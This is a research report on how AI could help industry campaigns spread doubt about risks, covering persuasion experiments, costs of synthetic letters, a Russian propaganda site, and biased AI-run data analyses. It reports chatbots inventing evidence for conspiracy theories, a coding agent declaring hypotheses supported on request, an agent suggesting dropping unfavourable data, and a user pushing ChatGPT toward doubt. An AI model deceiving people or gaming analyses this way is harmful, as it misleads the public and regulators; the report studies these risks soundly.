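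Corrections reversed the false beliefs. After the misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably given them false information, and a second AI with the full transcript rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 points in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below its level before the misleading conversation.

The experiments provided very good conditions for a correction, because it came within minutes, reached every participant, and addressed exactly what each one had heard. Readers of the tobacco companies' 1954 advertisement got no comparable correction. The experiments also cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers had to correct them before participants left.

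### An accuracy instruction and a model that refuses

In the third experiment, the team told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. With this instruction, it raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 4.6 points when arguing for it, compared with 11.9 points without the instruction. The instruction hardly changed how much it lowered belief when arguing against one. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really argue for it. It often began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points.

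When GPT-4o did comply, its effect was between 7 and 8 points, or 64% of what it had been without the accuracy instruction. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall drop largely to the conversations in which it did not comply, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of it. Much of the remaining effect probably came from true statements arranged to mislead, which an accuracy instruction may not stop.

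A campaigner has no reason to add such an instruction, so a model's behavior when its user wants it to mislead matters more. In the fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was allowed to invent evidence, like the other three models, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. As a result, belief fell by 14.0 points among people assigned to hear the case for their theory.

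GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly declines to spread conspiracy theories. One such model offers little protection by itself, because a campaigner can choose another, and Claude, Gemini and Grok tried to spread them in 88% to 97% of conversations. Refusing is also easier when a request is plainly improper, such as a request to argue that the moon landings were faked. But asking for the weaknesses in a study of pesticide exposure is an ordinary scientific task, and a model that refused it would also obstruct honest critics.

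### What people would say in public

The fourth experiment also tested whether the conversations changed what people would share. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. The case for the theory had much less effect. The proportion who would share a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 points with Grok, and chance could explain both increases.

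People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately half believe. If real posts follow the same pattern, a campaign cannot rely on the people it persuades to spread its message. But doubt can matter even if it stays private, because a smoker who has become less sure of the danger can keep smoking.

### A test with right answers and money

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found more of an advantage for the truth. The researchers gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet arguing for either the right answer or the wrong one.

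People working alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. That figure rose by 12.2 percentage points when Claude argued for the right answer and fell by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. Honest advice removed about two fifths of the errors people would otherwise have made, while deceptive advice spoiled about a fifth of their correct answers. The drop in points was still larger than the rise because people started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

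Participants also became warier as the quiz went on. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success in arguing for right ones showed no clear decline. After people had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed its later advice less often. People can learn this way only if they sometimes know enough to spot the AI's errors, which is much less likely when the subject is toxicology or climate modelling.

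### AI conversations with science sceptics

On scientific subjects, researchers have mostly tested whether AI can correct people. Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, studied 1,947 people who had a reservation about climate change or action against it, such as the belief that its causes are natural. A conversation with an AI weakened their conviction in that reservation. A standard message about the scientific consensus did not, although it improved their general attitudes to climate action. About 35% to 40% of the conversation's effect remained after a month. Hornsey and colleagues, in *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate scepticism*, had less encouraging results, with modest effects that varied between studies and tended to fade.

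The results for vaccines are also mixed. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) examined parents' willingness to vaccinate their children against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The study randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK to a short chatbot conversation, government leaflets or no message. The chatbot made parents more willing to vaccinate at first, but no more than the leaflets did. After 45 days the chatbot's effect had gone, while the leaflets still had a modest one. Neither increased the number of parents who reported a vaccination.

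*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou and colleagues, 2025) reported a better result with 2,671 parents in China. Over two weeks, 7.1% of those with access to a chatbot had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of those receiving usual care. The longer access may have helped, and usual care is easier to beat than a well-written leaflet.

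Opponents can also weaken a correction by attacking whoever gives it, as the tobacco industry's allies did with unwelcome studies. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. When they first read a short warning that the chatbot was biased against their political party, the chatbot's corrective effect fell by 28%.

None of these teams had an AI argue against climate science or vaccination, so the evidence that AI could spread doubt about these subjects is indirect. Part of it comes from research on how people react when experts seem to disagree.

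### When experts seem to disagree

*Public misperception about scientific agreement on global warming undermines climate policy support* (2011) describes an American survey in which people who thought scientists disagreed a lot were less certain that warming was happening and less supportive of climate policy. A survey alone cannot show whether the perceived disagreement caused these views, since people who dislike regulation may prefer to think the science is unsettled.

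Experiments give better evidence that perceived disagreement itself affects people's views. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, varied how much scientific agreement they described to survey participants and found that even modest dissent reduced support for environmental policy. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports an experiment with 755 people in which a piece of climate misinformation lowered both their estimate of scientific agreement and their belief that humans are causing climate change. In an earlier, smaller experiment by the same researchers, the knock-on effects on support for public action were inconsistent.

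This makes a campaign's task easier than winning the scientific argument. It only has to persuade readers that experts are divided, and can leave their understanding of the chemistry or the climate unchanged. AI could plausibly do this, because it readily shifted undecided people in the conspiracy experiments, but this inference combines results from separate studies. An experiment could test it directly by measuring perceived expert agreement and support for a specific rule before and after an AI's argument.

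### From conspiracy theories to technical risks

The finding most likely to carry over to technical risks is that people cannot check an AI's claims while they are talking to it. They may already have heard of the moon landings or the Kennedy assassination, but few people know anything about the dose at which a solvent damages the liver.

The size of the effects is less likely to carry over to doubt campaigns. Participants in the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues began undecided, with an average belief of about 55 in the first one, whereas a doubt campaign often has to unsettle people who accept that a danger is real. In the quiz, which is closer to that situation, most people resisted the wrong answers. On the other hand, a conspiracy theory is usually false and has little true evidence in its favour, which is probably why the accuracy instruction weakened the case for it so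 much. Genuine risks come with real gaps in the evidence and studies that found nothing, so a campaign has more facts to use, and the same instruction would probably restrain it less.

Corrections may also be weaker for new risks. Writers and investigators have spent decades rebutting the famous conspiracy theories, and AI systems learned from their work. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested AI conversations without that help, within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points, roughly half the 13-point effect on older theories in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*.

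Little was known about the gunman who shot at Trump, so the AI used fewer facts and arguments than it had with older conspiracy theories, and more often urged people to be cautious while the evidence was incomplete. That advice works against someone who claims to have uncovered a plot. The same advice about a chemical newly suspected of causing harm would favour a manufacturer that wants regulators to wait.

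## What does AI make cheaper, and does more volume buy more influence?

AI makes the writing in a doubt campaign almost free, but it lowers the cost of finding readers and earning their trust much less. Extra text therefore adds little influence over people who can ignore it. It can matter more when readers judge what other people think by the number of voices, or when an official has to deal with every message that arrives.

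### What gets cheaper and what does not

| What a campaign needs | What AI changes | What still costs money or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | A letter costs a cent or less | Choosing the argument and checking the result |
| Variants | Thousands of differently worded versions cost little more than copies | Very little |
| Translation | One writer can campaign in many languages | Checking that the result sounds local |
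| Replies | A chatbot answers within seconds, at any hour | Getting someone to start the conversation |
| Distribution | Software can post messages and fill in forms | Accounts that platforms have not closed, and advertising space |
| Attention | Almost nothing | Persuading people to look |
| Credibility | Almost nothing | A professor's name, or a newspaper's |
| Real identities | AI can invent a citizen's life story, but not the citizen | Finding people who agree to sign |

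AI lets campaigners reword a message thousands of times at almost no extra cost, so they can hide that the versions have a common source. They could always copy a message that many times for free, but identical wording shows that the copies are connected.

Cheap writing also lets smaller players enter the market. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the detection firm Alethea, says generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence services. Alethea profits from concern about such firms, but simple arithmetic supports his point about cost.

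### Twenty thousand letters

Suppose a manufacturer wants 20,000 differently worded letters, each 150 words long, opposing a limit on one of its chemicals. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A 150-word letter takes about 200 tokens, so all 20,000 take about 4 million. When Musser (2023) worked out what AI could save propagandists in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, OpenAI was charging $0.00006 per token for GPT-4. At that price the letters would have cost $240, or just over a cent each, plus a charge for the instructions the model had to read.

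Prices have fallen steeply since then. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling about 13-fold a year. Two years at that rate would reduce the $240 to about $1.40. The newest models cost more, but writing an ordinary letter doesn't require them.

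Human writers would need about 3,300 hours at ten minutes a letter, which would cost about $24,000 at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. A careful manufacturer using AI would want a person to check the letters. At a minute each, this would take about 330 hours and cost $2,400, more than a thousand times as much as the text itself, so further falls in the price of AI would hardly change the total. The manufacturer could avoid most of that expense by having a second AI system check the letters or by tolerating some mistakes.

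Musser modelled the same trade-off for Russian influence operations that post short messages on social media. Press reports put their writers' wages at between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and their output at between 5 and 25 posts an hour, from which Musser estimated an average cost of $0.44 per post. Having a person check AI drafts is cheaper than having them write whenever

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

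Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, and α is how many times faster the person can generate and check drafts than write posts. IC is the computing cost of a draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Because computing costs so little, AI saves money roughly when α > 1/p. If a person can generate and check drafts four times as fast as they can write posts, AI saves money when more than a quarter of the drafts are usable.

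Musser concluded that a model would save propagandists money once roughly 25% of its output was usable, and that a very reliable one could cut their writing costs by up to 70%. These figures describe the models of 2023, when Musser thought most campaigns would still need people to review drafts. Newer models produce fewer bad drafts, so the saving is probably larger now.

But writing may be a small part of an influence operation's budget. Musser points out that some operations may spend more on maintaining fake accounts and finding channels for their messages. At its height around the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people and published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, or about two and a half per person, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. It is quite possible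 that the count missed most of what they wrote. If it didn't, they spent most of their time on something other than writing.

### The cost of getting someone to listen

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what a campaign would have to spend to find an audience for a chatbot outside a paid experiment. They first ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people and found that chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made by human advocates and campaigns. They then bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and counted how many did.

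To compare the methods, they estimated the cost of gaining one supporter who would not otherwise have agreed. They assumed that 5 in 100 conversations had a lasting effect, so each extra supporter would take 20 conversations.

| Way of reaching people | Cost per person reached | Cost per extra supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
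| Paid participants on the research site Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube video advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | $100 |

Running the AI cost about 5 cents of the $3.68, and advertising made up nearly all the rest. If the AI had been free, the cost per supporter would have fallen by only a dollar.

The chatbots' apparent advantage over video depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that a conversation would work as well in real life as in their experiment, while a video would have only 1% of its experimental effect. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect would survive outside a survey. The lowest answer was 1% and the median was 14%. Using the median would reduce the cost of video to about $7 per supporter. Chen and colleagues chose the low figure because field studies usually find very small effects, and they acknowledge that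 they may have overstated what chatbots can do. This makes their estimates poor evidence that chatbots are cheaper than advertising. The estimates are still good evidence that getting people's attention costs far more than generating text.

Few people accepted the invitation to chat. Of the 8,253 who saw the advertisement offering payment, 73 (0.9%) made at least two statements to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 supporters. They tested chatbots from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models are more persuasive, which would lower the cost per supporter but would not make more people click.

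The same figures give a rough estimate of what the manufacturer would pay to put real names on its letters. The Meta advertisement that offered participants no payment cost $3.63 for each person who started a conversation. If each signature cost the same, 20,000 would cost about $73,000, three times the wages of the human writers. Inventing the signatories avoids that expense, so synthetic text is cheapest to use with false identities.

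### A propaganda site before and after AI

Outsiders can seldom observe when a real campaign starts using AI. One exception is DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. On 20 September 2023, it published an article, inadvertently including a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated the text. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared what the site published before and after that date, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

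Before the change, the site's operators copied articles word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with their own. Afterwards, they had AI rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. Instructions left in the published text show that they asked the AI for cynicism about the US government and NATO and a slant in favour of Republicans. They also had AI score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

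Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues used a busy earlier period as the baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase. The articles also covered a wider range of topics. A measure of how widely an article's content is spread over topics rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

To see whether quality suffered, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The older set was slightly more persuasive, but chance could explain the difference. Readers found the site equally credible with either set.

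AI gave DC Weekly's operators original wording and a consistent slant, and let them use mainstream reporting as raw material. It did not replace paid writers, because the operators had been stealing articles before. Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that the operators changed something else when they started using AI, such as their staff or budget. The study measured how much the site published, not how many people read it.

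The site's best-known success came from a single false story rather than from volume. The story accused President Zelenskyy of buying luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated it. It was one of more than a dozen carefully made false stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, for which the site's operators used the steady supply of news mainly as a backdrop. The thousands of ordinary articles probably helped by making the source look like a newspaper. A doubt campaign could use AI in the same way, to fill out the website of an apparently independent research institute that occasionally publishes a misleading report about a chemical.

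### What forged comments do to readers

Comments under an article give readers a rough idea of what other people think. *Science by social media* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 393 Americans. Each read a blog post that either accepted or rejected mainstream climate science, followed by ten invented comments that either all accepted the science or all rejected it.

When hostile comments followed the post that accepted the science, participants estimated that 48 in 100 readers agreed with it, compared with 65 when the comments were friendly. They also supported the post less themselves. But their belief that humans are changing the climate was almost identical in the two groups, at 3.40 and 3.41 on a five-point scale. They estimated agreement among climate scientists at 62% and 67%, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of about 100. The comments therefore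 changed participants' estimates of other readers' opinions much more than their own views on the climate.

On less familiar subjects, comments may affect opinions too. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, showed pro-Russian comments to 2,353 people. The comments, which cast doubt on Russian or Syrian responsibility for events such as the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal, shifted opinions and made people less certain. Each news item had only two comments, according to EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation. In a related article, Zerback and Töpfl report that a few forged comments can also bias what readers think the public believes.

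Fake grassroots ("astroturf") websites can have a similar effect. In an experiment on global warming, people who used astroturf sites became less certain about its causes than people who used genuine grassroots sites. The two kinds of site presumably also contained different arguments, so the astroturf sites' disguise may have contributed little to the effect.

A person can write two comments in a few minutes, so if two are enough to influence a reader, AI's advantage is that it can write them for thousands of articles. Adding more comments under each article may not increase their influence much. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of repetition in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, using posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19. Some of the 1,200 participants saw several copies of the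 same message, others saw versions ChatGPT had reworded, and a control group saw neither.

The reworded posts slightly raised participants' estimates of how many people agreed with the campaign's story, while the identical copies had no clear effect. But the difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance, and neither clearly increased belief among participants overall. Republicans who saw the reworded posts did become more likely to believe the specific false claims than Democrats did, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Copying also made people less willing to share the message, which was its clearest drawback. Most participants already thought the claims false, and many had heard them before, so reworded messages might do more to spread doubt about an unfamiliar chemical.

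### AI-written letters to state legislators

Politicians have more reason than most readers to care how many people hold an opinion. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators, an average of four or five each. Students wrote some, and GPT-3 wrote the rest after training on the students' examples. The emails took left-wing or right-wing positions on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, education and health care.

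Legislators answered the AI's emails almost as often as the students', with an overall difference of 2 percentage points. Kreps and Kriner report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that reply rates were virtually identical on gun control and health care. On education, the AI got slightly more replies, though chance could explain that. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, its reply rate was about 4 points lower.

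Some of the AI's mistakes were easy to spot. In one email, "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father. A newer model would rarely make that mistake, so the experiment probably understates how well AI-written letters would pass as human-written today.

The experiment varied who wrote the emails, but the researchers sent all of them under false identities. The replies therefore show that legislators' offices had trouble recognising false identities, whoever wrote the text. They do not show that a letter changed anyone's vote, since an office may answer politely and ignore the argument, or send a standard reply without considering it. Four or five emails are also too few to show whether 500 would have had more influence or merely aroused suspicion.

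### The argument that demand is the real limit

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown because demand limits its spread more than supply does. The internet already held far more false content than anyone could read, but most people saw little of it. A small minority, often strongly partisan or distrustful of institutions, consumed most of it. If few people want more, producing it more cheaply will not greatly increase how much people consume.

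The cost figures support this argument, as does the behaviour of at least one campaign with plenty of AI content. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, emails examples of its fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate, according to RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. If its operators could easily find an audience on their own, they would have little reason to contact the people most likely to expose them.

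The argument works best for false stories aimed at the general public. It is weaker for doubt campaigns, which can use true but selective claims that respectable outlets will print and ordinary readers will find reasonable. It also assumes that the audience can ignore the material. A newspaper reader can skip a dull letter about solvent limits, but a civil servant handling comments on the proposed limit has to deal with it.

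### When someone has to read what arrives

US federal agencies usually invite and consider public comments on the rules they propose. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) counts those published on regulations.gov, the website that most of the larger agencies use. The yearly average rose from about 46,000 in 2000 to 2007 to 1.52 million in 2016 to 2025. A few proposals that attracted enormous organised responses account for much of the total. The average had already increased sixfold by 2008 to 2015, so mass commenting did not depend on AI.

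The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Agencies concentrate on the distinct arguments, so twenty thousand versions of one objection should count as one. Large totals can still attract press coverage and create an impression of public opposition, which might influence the politicians above an agency. Until recently, though, a campaign that wanted only a large total did not need the letters, because people could manipulate the website's counter of submitted comments to show any number.

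Marcum and Paine's figures show how much mail agencies receive, but not whether it changed their rules. Processing the manufacturer's 20,000 letters at a minute each would take one official about eight working weeks, although the text might have cost only a few dollars. Software can reduce that burden by grouping letters that make the same point.

A smaller number of different technical objections would be harder to deal with. Suppose the manufacturer used AI to draft 200 of them, each citing real studies and challenging a separate assumption in the agency's risk assessment. Officials could not treat them as a single argument. If a toxicologist needed three hours to answer each one, the work would take 600 hours, nearly twice as long as reading all 20,000 letters. The manufacturer could gain from the delay without convincing anyone, as Philip Morris did with the second-hand smoke assessment.

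Some of those objections might be correct, and an agency that dismissed them because AI drafted them would make worse rules. AI can also help a small environmental group or a worker who has been ill write a technical comment that once required a consultant. Cheaper drafting gives an agency more arguments to assess from every side. A campaign that wants to delay a rule benefits from this extra work, even when its opponents create some of it.

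Officials may protect themselves by giving all letters less weight. Kreps and Kriner point out that the effort of writing used to show how strongly a constituent felt, and that AI weakens this signal. They suggest that legislators rely more on opinion polls and town meetings. These changes would make a flood of synthetic letters less useful, but they would also reduce the influence of someone who writes honestly about a local danger. A manufacturer would lose less influence because it can still send a lobbyist.

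## How can AI feed doubt into the scientific record?

AI can feed doubt into the scientific record by making it cheap to find, produce and write up real results that favour one side. A published study can change a regulator's risk assessment, whereas a citizen's letter is at most evidence of one person's opinion. In experiments from 2026, AI systems drew opposite conclusions from the same data, and reviewers accepted most of their analyses. The same systems can also expose a weak study for tens of dollars. There are still few documented attempts to use AI to cast doubt on an established risk, and in the two best-known ones the people involved gave their own names and were open about using AI.

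### Misleading people with true results

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a computer model of the tobacco companies' strategy. Simulated scientists choose between two options, such as an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. The new one is better, but nobody knows this at the start. In each round, the scientists who favour the new treatment test it on a fixed number of patients and share the results with some or all of their colleagues. Everyone then updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

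In the simulations, policymakers run no tests of their own and start out sceptical of the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result but passes on only those that make the new treatment look worse, a tactic called selective sharing. The propagandist invents nothing, and the scientists are honest and publish everything. Even so, in many runs the scientists settled on the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

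Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time. Some honest studies will still find a success rate below 50%, purely by chance. For a study with an even number of patients n and a true success rate p, the probability of this is

P(X < n/2) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to n/2 − 1

Here X is the number of successes, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i patients out of n. The table shows what happens when scientists divide 1,000 patients into studies of different sizes.

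| Patients per study | Number of studies | Chance that a study lands below 50% | Misleading studies to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 26% | 26 |
| 100 | 10 | 13% | 1 or 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Under 0.1% | Almost certainly none |

With the smallest studies, the propagandist has about 26 genuine results to pass on. They average about 3.5 successes in 10, so someone who saw only those studies would think the treatment worked about 35% of the time, while all 100 studies together would give a figure close to 55%.

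A small misleading study also affects a policymaker's beliefs more than an average study does. In the model, the policymaker is deciding whether the treatment works 55% or 45% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 55% by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same amount. An average study of 10 patients has one more success than failures, while an average misleading one has three more failures than successes, so it cancels about three average studies.

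If 20 scientists each test 10 patients in a round, about five of their studies will be misleading. A policymaker would then have to hear directly from 16 of the 20 scientists to offset what the propagandist sends. If each scientist tests 100 patients instead, hearing from two of them is enough. This calculation counts a misleading result twice if it arrives from both a scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues allowed this because repetition can make evidence more influential. They found that the propagandist was weaker without double counting, but still effective.

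The model's second strategy is biased production, in which the propagandist pays for studies and publishes only the favourable ones. Small studies help here too. With money for 1,000 patients, the propagandist could in theory run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the 450 or so failures, which support its case. A single study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly be unfavourable, leaving nothing to publish.

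Selective sharing is often a better choice for a campaigner than biased production, because other people pay for the research and industry funding doesn't taint it. Having more independent scientists always helps policymakers against biased production, but it can hurt them under selective sharing. Policymakers have time to listen to only a limited number of scientists, while the campaigner can choose from everything the scientists publish.

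The simulated policymakers are easier to mislead than most real ones because they never consider who selected the evidence. Real regulators can search the literature and combine all the studies they find, which would defeat the propagandist in this model. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that a model cannot show what delayed tobacco regulation. But their model does show that selective evidence alone can mislead people who reason correctly from what they are given.

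### Many analyses of one dataset

AI makes selective sharing easier. In 1954 the tobacco companies' research committee sent a pamphlet of favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. Someone had to read the literature to compile that pamphlet, whereas an LLM with web search can look through thousands of abstracts for studies that found no harm. If AI also leads scientists to publish many more small studies, there will be more misleading results for an LLM to find.

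AI changes biased production more. It cannot supply new patients, but much research on risks reanalyses existing data. An analyst has to decide whom to include, how to measure exposure and which other causes to adjust for, and several answers are often defensible, so even a large study can yield a result that suits a campaigner. If a campaigner divides the 1,000 patients in the example into ten groups of 100, perhaps by age or region, there is a 76% chance that the treatment will appear to fail in at least one group, although it works equally well in all of them.

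Human researchers have always had this freedom, but each analysis took them days or weeks. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) measured what happens when the work is done by AI agents, which are LLMs that can write and run their own analysis code. The researchers gave agents real data on four disputed questions, including whether coffee affects health and whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. Each agent's instructions contained a short paragraph stating a belief about the answer, then told it to analyse the data rigorously. The agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

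AI agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results on all four questions. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers shuffled the immigration figures so that there was no real relationship to find. The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they chose what to try next, and diverged further when they picked which model to report.

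Reviewers mostly found nothing seriously wrong. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and in a sample of 40, at least two of three human experts passed 31. The experts agreed with one another only loosely, so a pass is weak evidence that an analysis was sound. But the experts had about as much detail as a typical published article gives, so a journal's readers would probably be no better at judging the analyses.

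Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. The $6,000 requested in Philip Morris's memo for one ghostwritten report would pay for about 3,500 such analyses.

### Does the agent need to be told to cheat?

Other experiments suggest that a stated belief has less effect. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) used the same immigration question and data. Telling agents to assume an anti-immigration view changed their methods but did not shift their overall estimates or conclusions. The results probably differ in part because Miao's agents had to pick a single model out of 100, which gave a belief more chance to affect the outcome, while Alizadeh's could report dozens of estimates. The two teams also used different AI models.

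An explicit instruction had a much larger effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of its reports, up from 10%. It had stopped stating and applying a rule for what would count as support. The estimates hardly changed, so a reader who checked them against the conclusion could have noticed the problem.

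*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found the same pattern in nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But the share of runs that supported it was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when agents were encouraged to search for a supporting result than when they were told the hypothesis was implausible. An AI auditor rejected more than half of the runs in which agents were told to seek confirmation, and between a fifth and a quarter of the others. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it, even though the auditor could see every step of the work, whereas a journal's reviewers usually see only the final version.

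Whether a stated belief alone is enough to sway an AI agent hardly matters to a deliberate campaigner, who can give the agent explicit instructions. It matters more for honest researchers who mention what they expect to find. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents.

Some evidence of the problem also comes from ordinary work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped a company's staff analyse tests of its products. In some sessions, the agent suggested improper ways to get a positive result, such as dropping the days with unfavourable readings. Some staff had asked it outright whether any seven-day period would give a statistically significant result.

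A campaigner could also give an LLM the same instruction repeatedly and keep the answer they liked. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that LLMs' analyses varied between runs even with identical settings. Other studies use an LLM to label text, for example to sort documents by topic. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that small changes in the wording of the instruction can change enough labels to reverse such a study's conclusion.

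None of these experiments used data from a live regulatory dispute, and only a few of their questions concerned health. Even so, the results make it likely that a company could obtain a respectable-looking analysis that favours its product, if the data are ambiguous enough to allow one. When a danger is large and the evidence for it is consistent, as with smoking and lung cancer, few defensible analyses would fail to find it.

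### Using the same agents to check research

Anyone can use the same method to find out how much a published result depends on its authors' choices. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents list the defensible ways to analyse the data behind ten published business and economics papers. A separate agent rejected the invalid options before anyone saw a result, and others ran the rest and checked the code. This took hours and cost tens of dollars per paper. An earlier project that had 164 human teams all test the same finance hypotheses took about 27 person-years.

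The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten papers. Most of the effects kept their direction under other valid analyses, but many lost statistical significance. In two papers, no valid analysis produced an effect that was both significant and in the published direction. Five papers described their findings as robust in ways that their own data did not support.

Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is by its m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme. If researchers chose among plausible analyses at random, about 5% of results would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% of the human analyses of the immigration survey did. A regulator could calculate the m-value for a study that a manufacturer submits.

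Simple checks are also getting easier to run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers and concluded that such agents are becoming reliable at rerunning a study's original code. When Alizadeh and colleagues had agents reproduce a well-known paper on immigration, the work exposed a misprint in one of its tables and four unreported decisions about the data.

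These checks require access to the data, which gives companies an advantage. A campaigner can test every assumption in a public agency's published study while the company keeps its own data private. The results are also easy to use selectively. Many sound papers have at least one defensible analysis that weakens the finding, so a campaigner who checks only unwelcome studies will always have something to report. This would resemble what the propagandist does in Weatherall's model, but with criticisms selected instead of results.

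### An industry-funded AI reviewer

The Guardian's *How a new AI tool could amplify doubt in pollution science* (2025) describes an AI application, built by the risk analyst Tony Cox, that checks research papers for claims that confuse correlation with causation. The American Chemistry Council, the main US chemical industry lobby, has helped fund it. Cox previously did work for Philip Morris USA and the American Petroleum Institute, and he chaired a committee that advised the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on air pollution during Donald Trump's first term.

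Much of the account comes from emails that an advocacy group, the Energy and Policy Institute, obtained through public records requests. In February 2023, Cox asked ChatGPT whether PM2.5, the fine particles in polluted air, causes lung cancer, and it answered that there was strong evidence for this. He kept questioning it and later told colleagues, including a toxicologist at the Council, that he had finally gotten it to say that nobody actually knows whether current pollution levels cause lung cancer, "but it was a struggle to get there!" He then sought money for a tool that could do "critical thinking at scale".

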